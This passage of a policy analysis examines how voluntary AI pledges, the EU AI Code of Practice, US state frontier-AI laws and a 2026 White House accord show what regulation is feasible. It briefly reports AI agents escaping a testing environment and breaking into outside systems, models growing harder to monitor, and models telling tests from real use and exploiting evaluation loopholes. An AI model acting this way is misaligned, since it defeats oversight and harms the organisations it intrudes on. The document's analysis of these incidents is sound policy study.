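The European Commission announced the first signers of the AI Pact, just over 100 companies, in September 2024. According to its announcement, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), each company promised at least to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, identify which of its systems the Act would probably class as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI. More than half also made optional promises, such as keeping people in charge of AI systems or labelling deepfakes. The pledges have no legal force. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, drafted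 them and made revisions after hearing from companies.

By December 2025 more than 230 companies had signed the AI Pact. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them, but not Meta, Apple, Anthropic, Mistral AI or xAI. Their absence is weak evidence of what they were willing to do, because Anthropic and Mistral AI signed the whole Code of Practice in 2025 and xAI signed part of it. The Pact's core pledges also suit companies with many AI systems in use better than companies that mainly build models.

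Some signers sell help with compliance, including the consultancies Accenture, BearingPoint and PwC, the certification companies DEKRA and DNV, and Credo AI, which makes AI governance software. The SEC left such volunteers out of its XBRL cost estimates, but the European Commission's figures on the Pact do not separate them. According to those figures, 56% of signers are in software or IT services, and only 18% use AI without also supplying it. Many of the employers, schools and lenders that will use high-risk systems are in neither group.

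### "Initiated internal processes"

The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) announced that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core pledges. The AI Office had received 105 reports, fewer than half the number of signatories, because companies that joined later had not yet reached their reporting date. The claim about all signatories must therefore cover only the companies that had reported, or be based on something other than the reports.

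The larger weakness is the word "initiated", because a company with 100 AI systems would qualify whether it had checked all 100 against the Act's definition of high risk or only one. The Commission published no figures on how many systems companies had checked, how many proved to be high-risk or what the work had cost, and the program did not require anyone outside a company to confirm its account.

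Even if companies completed the core pledges, that would show little about the high-risk duties, which cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and system reliability. A company that lists its high-risk systems learns where those duties will apply, but does not show that it can meet them. The optional pledges are more relevant to those duties, but the Commission gave no count for any of them and has described them inconsistently. The Commission's announcement says that more than half of the signers went further by taking steps such as strengthening human oversight. Its *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* describes the same group's extra work as sharing training material, helping small companies and adapting existing data-protection procedures.

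Companies reported the most progress on training staff, but the law had required this training since February 2025, only four months after the first companies signed. By December, much of the progress they reported as voluntary was therefore already mandatory. Their progress still shows that companies can run training programs, though few people had doubted this.

The pledgers' difficulties are more informative than their successes. They said they needed timely standards and guidance and had trouble working out how the Act fits with other laws. As with the DORA dry run, other companies are probably struggling too. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office used questions from Pact webinars when it wrote guidance on the duties for general-purpose models.

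### From feedback to postponement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and a month later it said that feedback from the pledgers had contributed to the amendments. If the Commission is right, early adopters here helped to loosen and delay a requirement, whereas those in the earlier cases mostly gave regulators evidence that a requirement was feasible.

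The Commission's statement has some support, since the pledgers complained of late standards and these were a main reason for the delay. Companies normally show that a high-risk system complies by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission also blamed governments that had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies the Act needs.

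But the same document suggests that the pledgers' influence was small. It credits input from three public consultations (718 responses), a call for evidence (513 responses), a survey answered by 106 small businesses, and many private meetings. It mentions the AI Pact only as one of several initiatives that help companies understand the rules. The Commission had also invited the first pledgers to present their progress on 15 December, nearly four weeks after it published the proposal, although they may have sent comments earlier.

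The companies had other ways to make their case. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says that the trade association had led industry calls for simplification since early 2025. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, which had signed the Pact, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission could have heard the same complaint from one company through its pledge report, its trade association and its chief executive, so nobody can tell how much the report added.

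The change to the training duty is harder to explain as a response to the pledgers' experience, because they had reported strong progress on it. The Commission proposed to remove the duty from companies and have governments promote AI training instead. It objected that the duty was too vague to enforce, and a company can comply with a vague duty and still dislike it. The final law keeps a softer version. According to Cooley, companies no longer have to "ensure" a level of knowledge among staff, so they need less proof that they have done enough.

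The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law in July 2026 and took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The Commission had wanted those duties to start when standards or similar tools were available. The final version set fixed dates instead, so companies have a firmer deadline but no guarantee that the standards will be ready by then.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the official reasons for the amendments, the EU changed the Act partly because of experience from implementing parts of it. No company had yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so that experience could not show whether they were feasible. Postponing the duties does not show that they were infeasible, because most of the missing work was the responsibility of standards bodies and governments.

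The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and it expected no change in the effect on fundamental rights. That is hard to accept for a 16-month delay, during which job and loan applicants go without the new protections. In the 1973 case on car emissions, the D.C. Circuit at least compared the harm from granting a delay with the harm from refusing one. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 also lost some of the benefit of their preparation.

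### Who signed the Code

Drafting of the Code began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the model duties applied. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency** asks developers to record facts about each model, including its training data and energy use, on a standard form.
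- **Copyright** asks them to respect websites' instructions not to copy material, and to give rights holders somewhere to complain.
- **Safety and Security** applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act says carry "systemic risk", meaning that they could do harm on a large scale.

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by the beginning of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Some small companies listed in April were no longer on it. Signers may withdraw at any time, but the list does not include a reason for the change.

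xAI signed only the safety chapter. Outlook Business (2025) reports that the company considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and argued that it would restrict innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

Neither company said that it could not comply. Meta had published its own frontier safety framework in February 2025, so it already claimed to do some of what the safety chapter requires. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which involves the most demanding technical work, and rejected two chapters that mostly concern disclosure and legal policy. Both companies seem to have been unwilling rather than unable, though a company has little reason to admit that it can't comply.

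The number of signatures also exaggerates the support for the safety chapter, which the Commission describes as relevant to only a small number of developers. A signature from a company the chapter doesn't apply to is no evidence that the chapter is feasible.

Companies have a reason to sign the Code that is unrelated to whether they can easily meet its requirements. The European Commission says in its Q&A on the Code that it will focus on whether signers follow the Code, and that they will benefit from greater trust. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Refusing therefore spares a company less work than it might seem, since the AI Office will probably judge it against the Code anyway. Lighter supervision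 could attract developers to the Code much as surplus allowances attracted power plants to the Acid Rain Program.

### What the safety chapter took from companies

Much of the safety chapter follows frameworks that leading developers had already written for themselves. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the measures one by one, and several have clear precedents. It appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

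| Code's safety chapter | Earlier company framework |
|---|---|
| Define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that no model has reached | Anthropic (2023) promised to define tests for its fourth safety level before training any third-level model |
| Run quick tests at set points during a model's development | Anthropic (2023) tested after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase |
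| Leave a margin for error when judging risk | Anthropic (2023) set its warning thresholds below the level it considered dangerous |
| Release a model only if its risk is acceptable | OpenAI (2023) ruled out releasing models that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards |

These precedents show that at least one developer thought each measure workable. They are weaker evidence that developers carried the measures out, because each company judged its own compliance. Companies keep much of this freedom under the Code. Each still defines its own levels of risk and decides what is acceptable, but must justify those choices to the AI Office.

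Other measures went beyond what companies were doing, and most of these involve outsiders:

- Signers must give the AI Office a complete copy of their safety framework, with nothing blacked out, within five business days of finalising it. They must also send it a report on each model before release.
- They must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.
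- They must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to test. They must also publish how they choose evaluators, and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith.

Outside testing began before the Code. The nonprofit METR, for instance, had tested some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, but the companies could decline. The Code makes outside testing an obligation for companies that sign it.

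The drafters took at least one measure largely from outside the AI industry. The Code's Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who oversees risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is done properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this division of responsibilities with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It was published in October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code, to explain how developers should interpret the commitment, and it identifies the division of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification. Companies had therefore signed the Code while the Commission was still working out what this commitment meant, so their signatures are little evidence of how hard it will be to keep.

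Relying on the companies' frameworks could mislead the drafters in two ways. First, the frameworks came from some of the richest developers in the world, so a smaller company might find the same procedures expensive. The Code partly allows for this by letting small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. Second, the frameworks recorded what companies had chosen to promise, which may be much less than they could do.

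### Claims that the drafts grew weaker

The Code went through three drafts before the final version. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters said they had refined the measures after reviewing feedback but kept the same objectives.

In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act objected that the Code's third draft made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Companies complained that the Code asked too much, and Meta and xAI thought this was true even of the final version. When that version was published, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of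 practice*. She meant this as a reason to sign, but it also describes fairly well what worried the members of parliament.

Neither side's complaints show what was feasible. If drafters make a measure optional after companies object, few companies will try it, and nobody will find out whether the objection was sound. The UK government likewise lacked evidence about whether the ten security guidelines it left out of its law were feasible.

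### A year without enforcement

From 2 August 2025, developers releasing new models had to comply with the Act, but the Commission could not yet demand information, inspect models or impose fines. Developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also promised signers of the Code that it would not necessarily treat a failure to carry out every measure immediately as a breach, and that it would assume good faith and help them.

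In principle this period was a better source of evidence than the Pact. Companies knew the final text, they had to deal with a regulator, and some of the work was difficult enough to reveal real problems. The Commission said that cybersecurity measures, for example, might take time. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that supervision during this period was very cooperative. But most of what the AI Office learned stayed between it and the companies. The public saw mainly what they chose to publish, such as OpenAI's account of its safety practices, issued at the end of July 2026 and described in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

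The most revealing evidence came from accidents in the summer of 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. Both companies had signed the whole Code, so the incidents show that signing was not reliable evidence that a developer had its models under control. They do not prove that the Code's measures are infeasible, because outsiders do not know which of them the companies had fully carried out.

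### The first requests

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

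The AI Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The Office therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

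The safety questions focused on security and outside scrutiny, where the companies' earlier frameworks had provided the least evidence. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office questioned the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. That judgment may mean only that the documents left out details of the incidents, and it is not a finding that either company broke the Code.

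The Commission contacted both companies again in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for feasibility because a measure that developers could carry out when they signed the Code may become harder as their models change, whereas in the earlier cases experience usually made compliance easier.

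Public information about signers' compliance comes mostly from such remarks and news reports, not from assessments of individual companies. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on how much computing power a company uses and how its models perform in tests.

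It is even less clear how the Commission has treated companies that did not sign. It had warned that they might receive more requests, but it has not said whether Meta received any, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. The two companies known to have faced the closest questioning both signed the full code, so signing did not prevent scrutiny once something went wrong. xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

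The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office can then use what it has learned from enforcement, including from companies that never volunteered, but signers can choose whether to accept the new version.

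## Frontier AI in the United States: voluntary commitments, state laws and the 2026 accord

The EU already had a law when it asked developers to sign its Code, but the United States had no federal law on frontier AI, so the White House relied on promises from developers in 2023 and again in 2026. In between, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that turned some of the developers' existing practices into legal requirements.

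### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Nvidia and IBM, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on what their models could do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, so they were an early compliance window, although nobody had yet written the rules.

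*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) tested how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

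The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspected that the July signers scored higher because the commitments suited their business better, and the scores support this. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Knowing when a company signed therefore added little to knowing its position in the industry.

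### Why the scores were low

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A regulator can't conclude from these scores alone that this was the hardest promise to keep, because there are other explanations.

Secrecy is one possible explanation for the lowest score. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, but the study treated missing public evidence as a failure. Describing defences in detail may help thieves, so some companies probably did more than they disclosed. Secrecy cannot explain the next-lowest score, an average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

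Technical difficulty explains little of this. Offering a reward is not technically hard, and at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. The companies without a reward scheme were probably unwilling to offer one or had not made it a priority.

Some commitments also did not fit the companies that made them. Several signers mainly build on other developers' models and have few weights to protect. The same mismatch raised other scores. Helping people recognise AI-generated images and audio had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

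Vague wording also made compliance harder to judge. For example, companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers gave credit for fairly small steps because the text did not say what would be enough.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers made a more specific promise to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral AI and Inflection, had not published one.

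Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores reflect what the companies promised in these documents, not what they did. Eight companies appear in both studies.

| | 2023 commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
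| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in much the same order in both studies, but the scores measure different things. The White House study gave full credit for a minimum step, while Stelling and colleagues compared new documents with standards that took other industries decades to develop. They acknowledged that low scores might be natural at this stage.

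They also found that a company that, for each criterion, copied the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. They took this as a sign that higher scores were feasible.

This calculation resembles setting a separate floor for each pollutant, as the EPA does for toxic emissions. No company has adopted all the best practices, and the highest score for any one company is 34%. Combining promises should be easier than combining pollution controls, because a company can copy a rival's rule about board committees without changing how it tests its models. But a promise is weaker evidence that a requirement is feasible than a measured emission rate. Of the 65 best scores, 16 came from companies outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver.

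| | Median framework | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies can adopt methods that already work. Methods for analysing risk are harder to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, perhaps because nobody yet has a good way to measure it. A rule on governance would therefore require known practices, while a numerical limit on risk might require methods that do not exist.

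### Promises that companies weakened

Two companies weakened their frameworks while the SaferAI study was under way. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that promised outside tests of its safeguards and set specific capability thresholds. The final version, in August, contained neither, and often used "may" where the draft had used "would". Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyberattack skills exceeded the draft's thresholds. Google DeepMind cut the detail about how it would monitor models after release and stopped naming the committees responsible for safety. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added beyond that from competitors' models.

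Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original promises had proved impractical or merely inconvenient.

Anthropic did explain its changes. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment, implied by its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) reported that its third level of safeguards, in use since May 2025, "did prove feasible" at reasonable cost. This level includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company thought that higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

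Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's reasoning that if it paused while its competitors carried on, it would fall behind and less careful developers might take the lead. Anthropic therefore turned some of its future commitments, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept its existing safeguards.

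This account contains two obstacles, and a law could remove only one of them. If a safeguard is too expensive only because competitors skip it, a law that binds them all makes it affordable, so voluntary experience makes the requirement look harder than it would be under the law. The ten-firm example left out this effect because each firm's cost was the same whatever the others did. But binding every developer would not remove the other obstacle. Anthropic also cited a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable governments from stealing model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

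The old policy had also given Anthropic an incentive, much like the ratchet effect, not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The thresholds were hard to apply in any case. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A rule that relied on such thresholds would run into the same problem, because an inspector could not easily check whether a model had crossed one.

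Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, also point out that a footnote to the pause commitment had always allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They thought it better to be open about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

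### What three states made compulsory

California passed the first state law on frontier AI, SB 53, in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom had asked for an approach based more closely on evidence, and an expert group then recommended keeping to leading safety practices. New York later passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026.

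The three laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), except that Illinois also requires outside audits. Most of the duties had some precedent in what developers already did or had promised.

| Duty | What developers had done or promised |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025 |
| Follow it (in California, on pain of a fine of up to $1 million per violation) | No penalties applied, and xAI released Grok 4 without the test results its framework promised |
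| Report to the state on catastrophic risks | By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the federal government |
| Protect staff who report dangers | Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI had made fairly strong promises |
| Pay for an independent audit every year (Illinois only) | G42 had promised annual outside audits, and Anthropic a roughly annual review of its procedures |

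Self-selection matters less here than in most of the earlier cases, because the laws put their main duties on large developers, and most of the leading ones had already published a framework. But while the early evidence shows that large companies can write frameworks, it provides little information about whether they can follow them or whether an official could check that they do.

Auditing had the least precedent. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% on this criterion, but SaferAI had helped write the company's framework. Anthropic's review covered whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but gives companies another year before its duties on frameworks and audits begin.

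In one respect, the laws require less than the companies had promised. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the California law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find, although developers had voluntarily committed to do so. The criticism is accurate, but it omits that a company can be fined for failing to reduce a risk that it promised in its framework to reduce.

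Those fines also give companies a reason to promise less. A vague promise is hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The SaferAI researchers scored the company's voluntary policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. If other developers also keep a shorter document for regulators, a law that enforces companies' own promises will require less than those companies can do.

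Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### A law designed to produce evidence

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out how California could put this blueprint into practice.

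The Carnegie report starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for proof. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies a role in checking it. Federal lawmakers could then use California's experience when they write national rules. The EPA had a similar plan in 1973, when it let California go first with catalytic converters.

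A binding law gives better evidence than a pledge because companies that would rather stay out must also report. But under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework, whereas in 1975 every carmaker in California had to meet the same limits, measured in the same way. The state will therefore learn whether companies can keep the promises they chose to make, but not whether they could all meet one common standard.

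Much therefore depends on details that California has not yet settled. Singer and colleagues say these include which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. They are close to the subject, as one has since joined Anthropic and another the California Office of Emergency Services.

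### The 2026 accord

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the White House again sought promises from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

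The one-page accord asks each company to set up internal controls, have an internal team monitor them, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. Its most important line for later regulation is "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is therefore an early compliance window that is open now, although nobody has promised a federal rule.

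The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. The missing signatures are poor evidence that the two companies found the steps too hard. In the SaferAI study, Microsoft had the highest score of any company for internal audit.

| Score in the SaferAI study | Internal audit | Outside audit or review | Board oversight |
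|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| *Microsoft (did not sign)* | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |

Semafor and Politico both reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026). Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code a year earlier. Zuckerberg is unlikely to have wanted to raise rivals' costs, because Meta, with its low scores, would have had more to do than OpenAI or Anthropic. A wish to head off a stricter rule is a better explanation, but the reports do not establish why he proposed the accord.

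The signers disagree with the administration about what the accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself. Zuckerberg also called it a start. If lawmakers come to share Sacks's view, the accord could replace the rules it mentions, as voluntary programs did in the experiments on voters and officials described earlier.

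The accord originally had no timetable or penalties. The White House published dates for it on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safeguards |
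| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

None of these dates had passed by early December, so it is too soon to judge who has complied. Some companies will find parts of the list easy. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee that could reverse management's decisions, and Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to.

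The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company sets its own internal standards, so all six could meet every deadline with very different controls. Critics quoted by the Associated Press objected to the accord's vague wording and reliance on self-policing.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued in February that broader outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Six large companies must now find auditors within weeks. Their choices will show whether firms with the right skills exist or companies have to rely on general auditors, who can confirm that a control exists but may not be able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

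On 6 July, before the accord existed, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring audits of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent third party every year. If the companies hire auditors on time under the accord, they will have about a year's experience before the Illinois duty begins in January 2028. That experience will only partly carry over, because the accord's auditors will assess a company's own controls, while those in Illinois will check whether it complies with the law.

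Congress has not gone as far. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer that proposes federal rules may have found that it can comply with them, or may prefer them to the alternatives, so the proposal alone is weak evidence about what other companies could comply with.

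### Testing before release

The federal government can also learn about models by testing them itself. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models so that it could assess their risks. The other 14 signers of the 2023 commitments had no such agreements.

The government has since tried to make this more regular. An executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary testing framework, which the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Developers can submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The framework's threshold is classified, so outsiders may not know which models it is meant to cover.

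Companies can legally release a model without submitting it for testing, so the framework is not a licence. It could still work like one if skipping the test became too risky. The government buys AI as well as overseeing it, and officials might favour companies that cooperate. If an untested model caused serious harm, a court or the public might consider the company careless for skipping the test. These pressures could make the 30-day window a mandatory wait in practice.

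A regulator that issues licences can refuse one, but officials running a voluntary test have no such power. A company can choose which models to submit and can release a model whatever the results. The clearest evidence on whether the test works like a licence would come from a developer that skipped it. If that developer lost contracts or faced threats from officials, the comparison would be fair.

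Whether companies are free to decline the tests affects what the results can show about feasibility. If they are, those with the safest models are the most likely to take part, and the results will make the industry as a whole look safer than it is. Pressure to take part would reduce that bias. Either way, the results may be of little use to state regulators, because the framework promises companies confidentiality.

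Even a complete set of results could be misleading. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test that developers pass easily could therefore still miss dangerous abilities.

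## Setting standards from early data without inheriting its bias

To measure how misleading early adopters' results are, researchers have to observe the same thing in early and later adopters. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) does this for a program that mails letters to electricity customers. It uses 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million American households to test how well the first results predicted the later ones.

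### 111 trials of the same letter

Opower writes the letters, called Home Energy Reports, for electricity utilities. Each one compares a household's consumption with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggests ways to save. In every trial, the utility chose a group of customers and a lottery decided which of them received the letters. Only about 0.6% of those households opted out in the first year, so each trial gives a sound estimate for its own customers. However, the utilities decided whether and when to take part.

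Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101. One prediction gave more weight to households that resembled those in the later trials. The other adjusted the average for each known difference between the early and later households, such as how many had electric heating.

| | Average cut in electricity use in the first year |
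|---|---|
| First ten trials | 1.67% |
| Prediction for the next 101, by weighting households | 1.67% |
| Prediction for the next 101, by adjusting for differences | 1.92% |
| Actual result in the next 101 | 1.26% |

Predictions from the early trials were a third to a half too high. In a nationwide program, that error would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Adjusting for known differences between the early and later trials made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating save more, and the later trials had more of them, so the adjustment raised the estimate. But other differences, which the household data did not capture, lowered the actual savings.

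In the early trials, utilities tended to start with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. Little of this came from deliberately choosing the best places, because nobody yet knew whether the program would work on a large scale. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later trials.

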